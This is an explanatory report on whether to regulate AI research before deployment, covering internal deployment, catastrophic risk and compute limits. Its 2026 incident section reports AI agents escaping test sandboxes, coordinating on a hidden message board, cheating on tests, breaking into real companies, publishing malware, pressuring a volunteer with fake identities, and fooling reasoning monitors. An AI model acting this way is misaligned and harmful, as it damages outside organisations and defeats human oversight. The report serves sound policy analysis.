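# Regulating AI research rather than deployment: effects on catastrophic risk and reach across borders

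## What AI research is and why most rules begin at release

AI research is the work of producing new methods, models or knowledge about artificial intelligence, up to the point where someone outside the developer uses the result. It includes inventing a training technique, running experiments on it, and training and testing a full model. Deployment, or release, follows when the developer makes the system available to users outside its own organisation. Most AI law applies at deployment, much as most product law applies when a product is sold.

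Some researchers want the law to apply before release because of catastrophic risk, the chance of harm ranging from mass deaths to human extinction. A duty that begins at release comes too late if a model can do serious damage while its developer is still building it. This year's research could also make a much more dangerous system possible in five years, which rules on this year's products would not address. The objections are that research is hard to detect and define, that it can move to another country, and that much of it makes AI safer or more useful.

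The argument mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Scher (2026) writes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that progress in these models depends on compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the calculation used to train or run a model, and engineers measure it in individual arithmetic operations (FLOP). Algorithmic progress means better methods that let a developer reach a given capability with less compute. Scher, who also co-wrote a draft international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, argues that controls on compute alone would not be enough, because better algorithms and data would keep progress going.

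### One model from idea to release

A frontier model is built on many small ideas about method. To test one, a researcher changes some detail of how a network learns, trains one small model with the change and another without it, and compares the two. Such trials can take little compute. In a 2025 investigation that Scher cites, Barnett looked at the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3. Around half of them came from work on fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10^21 FLOP in total. (One H100-equivalent is the speed of a single Nvidia H100 chip, about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision.) Eight such chips at their rated speed perform 10^21 operations in roughly 35 hours. Real training runs slower, so the same work would take perhaps a few days.

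Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one. Scher cites research by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations differs between small and large scale. A developer therefore has to repeat promising trials with more compute before using the ideas in a full training run, and these larger trials start to need a data centre.

Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, serves as an example from here on. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, published in April 2026, is the company's report on how it trained and tested the model. Anthropic collected and filtered text from the public internet, from public and private datasets and from the output of other models. It used this text for pre-training, the long run in which a model learns general patterns from data. Pre-training generally needs large amounts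 of compute and data, which according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes it particularly sensitive to policies on access to either. Anthropic then used post-training to turn the result into an assistant that behaves as the company wants. During training, it saved and tested "snapshots" of the unfinished model, including a "helpful only" version with no safeguards. Training and testing therefore overlap, and the model that staff test is often not the one that customers would get.

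Early results suggested that the model was very capable. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use a model widely, in case it damaged the company's own infrastructure. An early version went into internal use on 24 February 2026. Outside testers, including government organisations, also examined the model for risks such as cyberattack and loss of control. After seeing how well it could find and exploit software flaws, Anthropic decided against general release and gave access only to a few partner organisations, for defensive cybersecurity.

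A law that follows the usual pattern would begin to apply when those partners, the first outsiders to use the model for their own work, got access. By then Anthropic's staff had been using it for weeks. The gap can be longer. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public did.

That interval is called internal deployment, and people define it in two ways. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines it as making a system available exclusively inside the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines it by task, as using a model for work that shapes the developer's own research or infrastructure, such as writing training code or generating training data. Under the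 first definition, a model stops being internally deployed as soon as customers can buy it, even if it goes on writing the code for its successor. The safer definition for a drafter is the wider one, which covers a developer's use of its own model inside the organisation, whether or not the model ever reaches the public. It also shows why the line between research and use is blurry, since using a model to design and run experiments is itself AI research.

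The Mythos case also illustrates two kinds of catastrophic risk. Short-term risk comes from models that developers are building and testing now. The 24-hour review was a precaution against this kind of risk, though the harm in question was much smaller. Long-term risk comes from more capable later systems that today's research makes possible. Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from Mythos itself to be low, but was alarmed that the world seemed to be moving quickly toward superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry. Algorithmic progress adds to the long-term risk because published methods stay available to everyone who trains a model later. It will also probably let developers carry out dangerous training runs with less and less compute, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns.

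A drafter should check which harms a text counts as catastrophic, because the threshold varies widely. Anthropic uses the word in its voluntary safety policy for existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. For regulatory compliance, it uses a definition that includes a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage.

### Why the rules start where they do

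Kwon and Casper trace the practice of starting rules at release to product regulation, which assumes that development ends before deployment begins, that the risk comes from outside use, and that duties begin when a product enters the market. These assumptions are roughly true of a toaster, but none of them is true of a model that works inside the company for months with permission to change code or launch training runs.

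Lawmakers have begun to address companies' internal use of AI models, but unevenly. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, explicitly cover internal use and require quarterly summaries about it, though Kwon and Casper point out that neither statute defines key trigger words such as "extensively". The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from the same year, would be enforced only from external release, regardless of what the model could do before then. The EU's AI Act arguably reaches some internal use but exempts systems that serve only scientific research and development. Even the two state laws mainly add reporting on models that already work, and do not require licenses for the experiments that led to them.

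Regulators can act before a product reaches the market. Kwon and Casper give two examples from the United States, where nuclear inspectors work on site at power plants and drug companies must submit trial protocols before and during testing. But these activities are harder to hide than AI research, because a reactor is easy to find and a drug trial needs patients.

### Why research is hard to see

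Once a system is released, customers complain about it, outside researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors study it. Internal work produces none of these signals, so regulators know only what the company chooses to tell them. Kwon and Casper describe the circular problem this creates under the federal bill. Officials could demand code, data and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), but they would first have to know which company to ask.

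Research also needs few people. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to frontier development, with tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate. The count reaches tens of millions only if it includes every software engineer and AI chip company employee. A small group is easier to hide, but also easier to watch once somebody has a list of names. The list will become less useful as AI systems take over more of the research, since anyone can copy a program and run it in secret.

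AI research produces code, experiment logs and weights. These files fit on a drive and cross a border in seconds. Scher notes that they can also help an investigator, because research is difficult enough that people write down what they tried, and a search of their computers may turn up a record of it.

The classic statement of the problem is older than any of today's frontier models. Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, an article by a practising American lawyer, described AI development with four words, two of which sound identical:

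- Discreet: the work needs little visible infrastructure. Someone with a laptop can contribute from a dorm room.
- Diffuse: the people who work on a single component may live far apart and belong to no common organisation.
- Discrete: different people may design the components at different times and places, without coordinating or knowing what the parts will end up in.
- Opaque: outsiders may be unable to find out how the finished system works, even by taking it apart.

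Scherer's example was scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code. On one day in April 2015, nine users made nineteen changes to it, and those whose profiles gave a location were spread across four countries. The major hazards of the twentieth century, such as nuclear plants and heavy industry, needed expensive buildings with staff on site, so regulators could easily tell who was responsible and where they were. Scherer warned that one country's rules for its own citizens might barely affect an AI project, and that a firm could move the work offshore if it found the rules too intrusive.

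He did not think regulation was hopeless, because large companies were already buying up the field (Google had paid $500 million for the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014). If computing power turned out to be crucial, only governments and big corporations might be able to build the strongest systems for many years. That was a good guess. Frontier training runs now take a great deal of hardware and happen at a handful of well-known companies, so they are no longer discreet or diffuse. The early experiments that fit on eight chips still are, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

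### The early dispute, 2010 to 2016

Proposals to regulate the research itself also predate the current models. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox (2012) proposed review boards for AI modelled on those in medical ethics. Boards at American universities have vetted experiments on human subjects since the 1970s, and Yampolskiy and Fox argued that they had managed to regulate practice despite weak formal powers. For AI, a panel of experts would decide whether each research proposal concerned narrow AI, meaning a system for one domain, or might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they meant AI at roughly human level or above. Narrow work could go ahead. Work towards AGI would face restrictions ranging from supervision and funding limits to a partial or complete ban, while research on safety measures would be encouraged.

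This scheme depends on distinguishing narrow AI from general AI. Yampolskiy and Fox gave mail sorting and spellchecking as examples of narrow AI, and in 2012 those were separate programs. Today one general-purpose model corrects spelling and writes research code, so a board that applied their test to frontier AI would classify little of it as narrow.

Two years before them, the law professor John McGinnis argued against any such control in *Accelerating AI* (2010), a reply to the computer scientist Bill Joy, who wanted humanity to give up the technologies that lead to strong AI. McGinnis reasoned that no state would give them up alone, because computing power decides military strength, and that if the United States did so, it would only increase the incentive for rogue states to pursue them. He thought a global agreement would be harder to verify than limits on nuclear weapons, which states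 had failed to verify even though such weapons need large plants and can be developed in only a few known ways. AI can be developed in many ways, and the research "can be done in a garage". He doubted that a government could enforce a ban even on its own residents. He also thought that scientists who sincerely wanted to comply would struggle, because nobody can predict which discoveries will drive AI forward in the long run. He made that point about an oath for scientists that Joy had suggested, but it applies at least as strongly to a review board.

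McGinnis preferred to fund safety. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would award grants, as the US National Institutes of Health do in medicine, to projects that both advanced AI and built in safeguards. He rejected a prize, arguing that nobody could yet define the goal clearly enough to judge a winner. According to *Regulation and AI Risk*, an overview on the online forum LessWrong, Kaushal and Nolan took a similar position in 2015, arguing that rules would give a speed advantage to any project willing to dodge them and that governments should therefore fund projects that met set criteria. Scherer objected that private investment would far exceed any plausible public budget, and that someone would still have to make companies adopt the safety researchers' findings. He proposed that an agency certify AI systems. Makers and operators of certified systems would have limited liability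 for harm, while those of uncertified systems would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even without fault.

McGinnis's premise that AI research can be done in a garage is now his weakest, at least for training frontier models. His point about prediction still holds, and so does his worry about other countries, because being able to see the hardware at home doesn't remove it.

### Two questions for a drafter

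This report covers whether rules on AI research would lower the risk of catastrophe, in the short term and the long term, and whether one jurisdiction's rules can reach research done in another. A domestic rule may prevent an accident in a domestic laboratory even if it does not reach research abroad, so McGinnis was too quick to conclude that rules that stop at the border cannot make anyone safer. How much of the benefit remains depends on leakage, meaning restricted research that continues or moves where the rule does not reach.

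Lawyers distinguish two powers that affect how far a state's rules reach. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to apply a rule to someone, in some cases even a person or company abroad. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to investigate and punish that person or company, and it normally stops at the border unless the other state agrees to help.

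## Identifying the dangers that arise before release

The short-term case for rules on research is based on four dangers. Someone could steal or leak an unreleased model. The model could act outside its test environment. A person with inside access could misuse it, or the developer could let it help build its successor without proper supervision. A rule that applies only from release would miss some of these dangers completely and others in part. The evidence is strongest for models acting outside their test environments, which happened several times in 2026.

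### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents, taking many steps on a computer without a person directing each one. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. To measure the models' full ability, it left off safeguards that customers' versions have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of what followed came from an internal research model about as large as the company's GPT-5.6 Sol. In an earlier statement, OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release this model.

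The agents found ways to reach the internet and exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Between 11 and 13 July, while looking for ways to cheat on the test, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into four accounts on four other services. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the shared message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The three work for METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risk. They had six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their account.

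Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect it with its own tests until 20 July, and disclosed its part the next day. According to a technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, its staff had seen warning signs for weeks. In late May a team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet a day later.

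After the disclosure, OpenAI locked away the research model and paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

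Most of these protections already existed. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this test by a factor of more than 100. It also found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The company was already monitoring many training runs and most internal coding, but it was not monitoring these tests. The model therefore ran with the fewest protections when its developer knew least about it, which may be the best single argument for a research rule.

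OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three break-ins at three organisations. An outside partner had built the tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

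- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry. It stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

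At first, Anthropic could reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic had stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day the review began.

In July Anthropic called the break-ins closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (how well the models' behaviour matches their developer's intentions). In September it took much of that back. It had found a fourth case, from January, and now thought that the models had explained away evidence that the internet was real and had pursued their task recklessly. In a simulated copy of the malicious-software case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The research model had stopped, but this looked partly like luck, because it usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran it from points in the same transcript. METR has agreed to investigate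 all four cases.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident of its own. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July, in which it deliberately gave agents internet access. In ten of the runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent created fake identities to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agents.

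A rule that applies at release comes too late for this danger. It would never have applied to OpenAI's research model. For models that do reach customers, it would have required safeguards on the customers' version, but the testers ran a version without them. The harm was still far from catastrophic. Several companies lost credentials and data, and nobody has reported a death or an injury. The incidents show that the route exists, but outsiders lack the figures to estimate how likely it is to end in disaster. In a follow-up letter, US Rep. Casar's office complained that Anthropic had not said how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year. The European Commission has also questioned both companies, though the AI Act's research exemption may complicate any case, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic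 replies as probes loom*.

### Theft and leaks

A developer that decides a model is too dangerous to release still has it. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), points out that developers can create such models by accident, or safety researchers can build them on purpose, and that someone could then steal them. A release rule cannot help here, because the thief decides when the model goes into use. The model's safeguards would not last long either. Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, cite a study in which researchers removed the safety filters from one of Meta's open models with less than $200 worth of technical resources.

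There is little public evidence of actual theft. CFG's example is the leak of Meta's LLaMA model, but Meta had already shared LLaMA with outside researchers, so a rule on release could have covered it. VPNCentral's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment*, which relays a Bloomberg story, describes a similar case involving Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic restricted to a few partners. A small group of unauthorised users reportedly reached it through a vendor's systems on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. They reportedly used the model, which is less serious than copying its weights because a developer can cut off a user but cannot recall a copied file.

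Anthropic slowed its other work to guard against theft. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its security team judged in early April that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that held weights or customer data. A research rule could require the same of every frontier developer, including those that would rather keep their engineers working on products.

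### People with inside access

Insiders can often use a model without the filters applied to customers, and there can be many such insiders. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters against help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where paid contractors talk to Anthropic's models and grade their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and outside vendors had vetted them, many with weak screening. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging, so checking for misuse required going back to the raw transcripts.

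The timing of a release rule matters less here than which version of the model it covers. Anthropic was already selling models with these filters, so it could have fully met a release rule while the contractors used the same models unfiltered. A drafter also has to decide whether 50,000 contractors count as inside the organisation. If they do, only a rule on internal access covers their use; otherwise, giving them the model was a release.

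### Models that build their successors

The remaining danger comes from internal deployment, and is harder to picture because it doesn't require a break-in. Pistillo summarises the worry that, as models do more of the work on their successors, people could become unable to understand, audit or control the resulting systems. Such work might also speed up progress sharply, which is a long-term question. The companies aim to have models do more of this work. OpenAI said in 2025 that it could have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

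No catastrophe has come from this, but the 2026 incidents show how a fault could pass unnoticed from training into a finished model. OpenAI trained its research model while agents were using the improvised message board, and unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to that model. A model supervising such a run might miss the fault or share it. AI monitoring can also fail. Anthropic found that its new after-the-fact monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because they accepted the model's conclusion that it was in a simulation.

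Outside checks on internal use depend on the developer's consent. In *Risk Report: February 2026*, Anthropic argued that there was very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported this conclusion. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined a later Anthropic report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's own text, and Anthropic could veto publication. It asked for minor changes and redacted nothing, but another company could use a veto differently or never invite a reviewer.

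A rule that applies only at release does not cover a successor model that the developer keeps for internal use. If the developer does sell the model, tests at release offer a second chance to find the fault. These tests are worth having but may miss it. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks did not reveal misalignment as severe as it later found in Mythos 5.

### The case for regulating use instead

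Many researchers would rather regulate what people do with AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the main defences against misuse belong downstream of the model. A model that writes a persuasive email cannot detect whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, but an email provider can scan messages for fraud whoever wrote them. Anderljung and Korinek, who want rules on development as well, agree that rules close to the harm can deal with many of the problems. They give the example of DNA synthesis companies screening orders for dangerous pathogens, which works whether or not the customer used AI.

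Supporters of this view can also argue that nearly all present harm depends on deployment, because an unreleased model has no customers to defraud or mislead. They are right about everyday harms, which is a good reason not to replace deployment rules with research rules. The argument is less convincing for catastrophic risk, because a developer's most capable model is often not yet released. The 2026 break-ins also hurt organisations that were not customers and had no part in the tests.

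Rules on use are easier to define, too. Hacking, impersonation and the release of pathogens are already crimes, and a prosecutor can bring a case without deciding what counts as frontier research. But these laws usually require intent. OpenAI described its agents' conduct as "dangerous actions that no human directed", and nobody at either company intended a break-in. Strict liability, which Scherer proposed for uncertified systems, would give developers a reason to be careful. But after a catastrophe, the damage would exceed what any company could pay, and there might be nobody left to sue.

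The strongest objection is that development rules burden harmless work. Most AI research is nowhere near dangerous, and a student who compares two small networks should not need a permit. Anderljung and Korinek reply that a rule can apply only above a compute threshold, such as the 10^26 operations in President Biden's 2023 executive order, so that it would cover only a handful of rich companies. They concede that this could concentrate the market further, and propose subsidizing smaller developers and using antitrust law. They also concede that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is only a proxy for risk. If small models came to dominate, they write, regulators might have to return to regulating use.

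These replies support research rules only against theft, escape and unsupervised internal use, which call for duties that start before release. Rules on use and release remain the better tool against misuse by customers. Aviation regulators already work at both stages, approving an aircraft before it flies and deciding who may fly it.

### How a research rule could make testing worse

A careless research rule could raise the short-term risk, because safety testing often requires conditions the rule would forbid. AISI switches off developers' filters to find out the most a model can do. If it tested only the filtered version, it would learn how well the filters work but could miss what the model would do for someone who stole it.

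Some safety research requires someone to build a dangerous model. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own training exercises in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside companies and gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy an automated grader's criteria. The model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did nothing as severe. The experiment gave developers evidence that cheating in training can lead to dangerous behaviour elsewhere, and therefore a reason to fix faulty exercises. A ban on building models with dangerous tendencies would have prevented the experiment. CFG, which wants limits before development, compares this kind of work to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. The comparison is fair, and it is a reason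 to guard such models closely.

Delaying tests also has drawbacks. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models after the incidents, and during such a pause outsiders learn nothing new about what those models can do. If every test needed official approval, developers might run fewer of them. Anthropic found its break-ins by searching its own records, and companies might have less reason to search if they expected a fine for each discovery. Requiring companies to search and report, with lighter penalties for prompt disclosure, might offset this.

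More outside testing also creates risks, because each tester becomes another target for attackers. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. AISI's incident also shows that a rule aimed only at developers would leave out evaluators, who run the same models with the same safeguards removed.

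Conditions on how people test models would do less harm than limits on what they may test. Anthropic now asks its partners to check that the sandbox is sealed before every test, to state in the instructions what the model may and may not do, and to monitor each run live. Partners should also confirm that the task has a solution. That check matters because OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its hacking test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Such conditions take time and money, but they still let the tester find out how dangerous the model is.

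### Five scenarios compared

The table applies two hypothetical national rules to five catastrophes. From training through internal use, the research rule requires developers and testers to guard weights, limit access, isolate tests and monitor models. The deployment rule requires developers to test a model and add safeguards before outsiders can use it. The answers assume that everyone under a rule tries to comply.

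| Scenario | Research rule | Deployment rule | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee copies an unreleased model and sells it to a group that attacks power grids. | Probably. Fewer people could reach the weights, and monitoring might catch the copying. | No. The developer never released the model. | Research rule |
| A model under test gets onto the internet and disables hospital systems in several countries. | Probably. A sealed sandbox or live monitoring could stop it early. | No. The safeguards cover the customers' version. | Research rule |
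| A customer gets round a released model's safeguards and uses its advice to make a pathogen. | Hardly. The developer kept the model secure, and the misuse began after release. | Perhaps. Better safeguards and checks on customers would make it harder. | Deployment rule |
| A model used internally leaves a hidden fault in its successor, which the developer sells widely. | Perhaps. Staff could review the model's changes to training code. | Perhaps. Tests at release might find the fault, though they can miss serious ones. | Both |
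| A developer in a country with neither rule loses control of a model it is building. | No. | No. | Neither |

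## Estimating the effect on long-term risk

A limit on training compute becomes less effective as algorithms improve, because someone can eventually train a dangerous model within it. The regulator can lower the limit, but must then monitor smaller and more numerous groups of chips. Rules on research could slow the improvement in algorithms itself, and their long-term value depends mostly on how much delay that creates.

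Three numbers determine how long a limit lasts. C is the compute that a capability needs today, L is the legal limit, and g is the factor by which methods improve each year. If g is 3, a developer needs a third as much compute after one year, a ninth after two, and C/g^t after t years. The limit fails when this amount has fallen to L. Solving for the time gives

T = ln(C/L) / ln(g)

where T is in years and ln is the natural logarithm. Say that a dangerous capability now takes 10^26 FLOP and the limit is 10^24, roughly what 32 H100 chips can do in a year at their rated speed. T is then 4.2 years if g is 3, 2.0 years if g is 10 and 1.1 years if g is 60. Nobody knows C for a capability that doesn't exist yet. If it turns out to be ten times higher, T grows by 2.1 years at g = 3, but by only about seven months at g = 60.

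Limits on compute would still slow AI development considerably. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, while efficiency has improved by a factor of two to six a year. Because the two multiply, their contributions are best compared on a logarithmic scale, where compute accounts for between 47% and 70% of the combined growth. A cap on compute would stop that share of the growth but would not stop efficiency gains.

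### How fast methods improve

The most widely used estimate of g is 3, which Ho and colleagues obtained in 2024 by fitting a statistical model to data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pre-training. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Anson Ho raises his estimate to about 10, now including post-training. He gives an 80% chance that g lies between 2 and 50, but says his guess might change from one day to the next.

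Scher got higher numbers from newer models in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of performance on an index of standard tests, he found the least compute any model had needed, then measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels was a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average was close to 60. The individual results ranged from 2 to about 30,000, which one commenter took as a sign that the method was unreliable. The commenter also suspected that two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, were responsible for the result, but when Scher removed both, the average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The commenter withdrew that objection and agreed that a factor of 3 a year was too low for this kind of progress, but still thought Scher's figures were too high, partly because developers increasingly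 tune models to the tests.

Such comparisons can be very misleading when there is little data. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a careless calculation from this one pair would compound the fivefold gain every month, giving an efficiency gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times, per year, whereas the paper's main method gives about 6 times per year.

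Controlled experiments give much lower figures. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025 and found that efficiency rose by a factor of 1.57 a year. Over the whole period, better data contributed a factor of 12.0 and better model design a factor of 3.7. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates a factor of about 1.6 a year with data and model size held fixed.

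These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Small experiments miss gains that appear only in large models. Scher's figures include distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. One early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original's capabilities using 3% of the training compute. Distillation helps developers catch up with an existing model but can't by itself take them beyond it. A drafter should therefore assume a high g for a capability that some developer has already reached and a lower one for a capability that the limit has so far kept everyone from reaching.

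| Estimate | What it covers | g | T, if C is 100 times L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public methods and data in small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 10.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 4.2 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training | 6 | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI | All training, one researcher's best guess | 10 | 2.0 years |
| Scher's catch-up estimate | Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 1.7 to 1.1 years |

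### How much compute a new method needs

All these figures come from years in which leading researchers had plenty of compute. A tight limit on compute might also leave too little for the experiments that produce new methods, and g would then fall even without a separate rule on research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined this possibility. Barnett works with Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose staff want governments to be able to halt frontier AI.

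He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from their predecessors. He chose these models because they were among the best open ones of their time and their developers had described the training in detail. For each innovation, he estimated the total compute used to train the models for the original paper and noted the combined speed of the chips. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, came from about 4 × 10^19 FLOP of experiments on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, which together were about a tenth as fast as a single H100.

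Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no FLOP. Many of them were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so nobody had to train a full model to check that they worked. Some still needed a lot of hardware. Developing ZeRO, a technique for spreading training over many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

Barnett found that a cap of eight H100s would have allowed about half of the innovations on the list, as would a cap on total operations equal to what OpenAI used to train its 2019 model GPT-2. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But the compute used in the experiments, excluding those that used almost no FLOP, rose by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the trends continue to 2028, the typical innovation will need about 1,000 H100s or 10^24 FLOP, and caps at that level might begin to slow research.

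Gaps in Barnett's data bias his estimate in both directions. Published papers leave out failed experiments and often the later trials at larger scale, so researchers used more compute than he counted. Under a cap, though, they would have economised, perhaps by running smaller trials and stopping the bad ones sooner. He could not include the private methods of companies such as OpenAI, and he left out post-training. Some papers did not report their hardware. DeepSeek tends to cite its own work, which supplied five of the 17 innovations he listed for DeepSeek-V3. The most serious gap is that he counted innovations without weighting them by importance, so half of the list could account for far more or far less than half of the progress.

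In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much individual improvements contributed to algorithmic efficiency, which Ho and colleagues had estimated rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team replaced modern components in small models with older ones and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the changes they tested improved efficiency 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold, so the improvements overlap. Even after the team included published estimates for changes they had not tested, the total gain for small models was still less than 100-fold.

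They attribute most of the missing gain to two changes whose benefits grow with compute: the move from the older LSTM network design to the Transformer, and a correction to how developers split compute between model size and training data. When the team extrapolated to the amount of compute used for training in 2023, these two changes made up 88% of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. They infer that limits on compute, including legal ones, may slow algorithmic progress substantially. Researchers with little compute would lose most of the benefit of such changes and might not notice that a new method was good.

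The Transformer shows how the findings of both papers can be true. Its inventors used so little hardware that a cap of eight H100s would not have stopped them, but anyone restricted to tiny models would have gained little from it. A cap can therefore allow a discovery and still prevent most of its benefit, but only if the cap is very low. The 2023 budget in the extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues is 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, so a developer allowed to use 10^24 FLOP would get nearly all of the benefit from both changes.

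There are also reasons to doubt the extrapolation. The experiments stopped at around 10^18 FLOP and left out post-training and everything after 2023. Epoch AI points out that the team projected the results across about five orders of magnitude. Ho observes that capabilities rose over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than larger scale. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, take an intermediate position. In their small models, methods that work at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5, and they concluded that hardware limits may slow progress but cannot stop it.

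If compute stopped growing, g would probably fall below its historical value, because some of the measured gain came from larger training runs. It might fall as low as 1.6, in which case a limit of 10^24 FLOP would last almost ten years even without a rule on research. But nobody has tested this at the relevant scale.

### An illustration of leakage

Suppose a government adds a ban on some frontier research to the limit on compute. The calculation below is an illustration, and most of its inputs are guesses.

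If g = 3, the limit lasts T = 4.2 years without the ban. We assume that the ban cuts restricted research to 10% of its former level wherever it applies, and that ln(g) is proportional to the square root of the world's total research effort. A worldwide ban therefore cuts total effort to 0.1 of its former level. The square root of 0.1 is about 0.32, so ln(g) falls from 1.10 to 0.35, g falls to about 1.4, and T rises to about 13 years.

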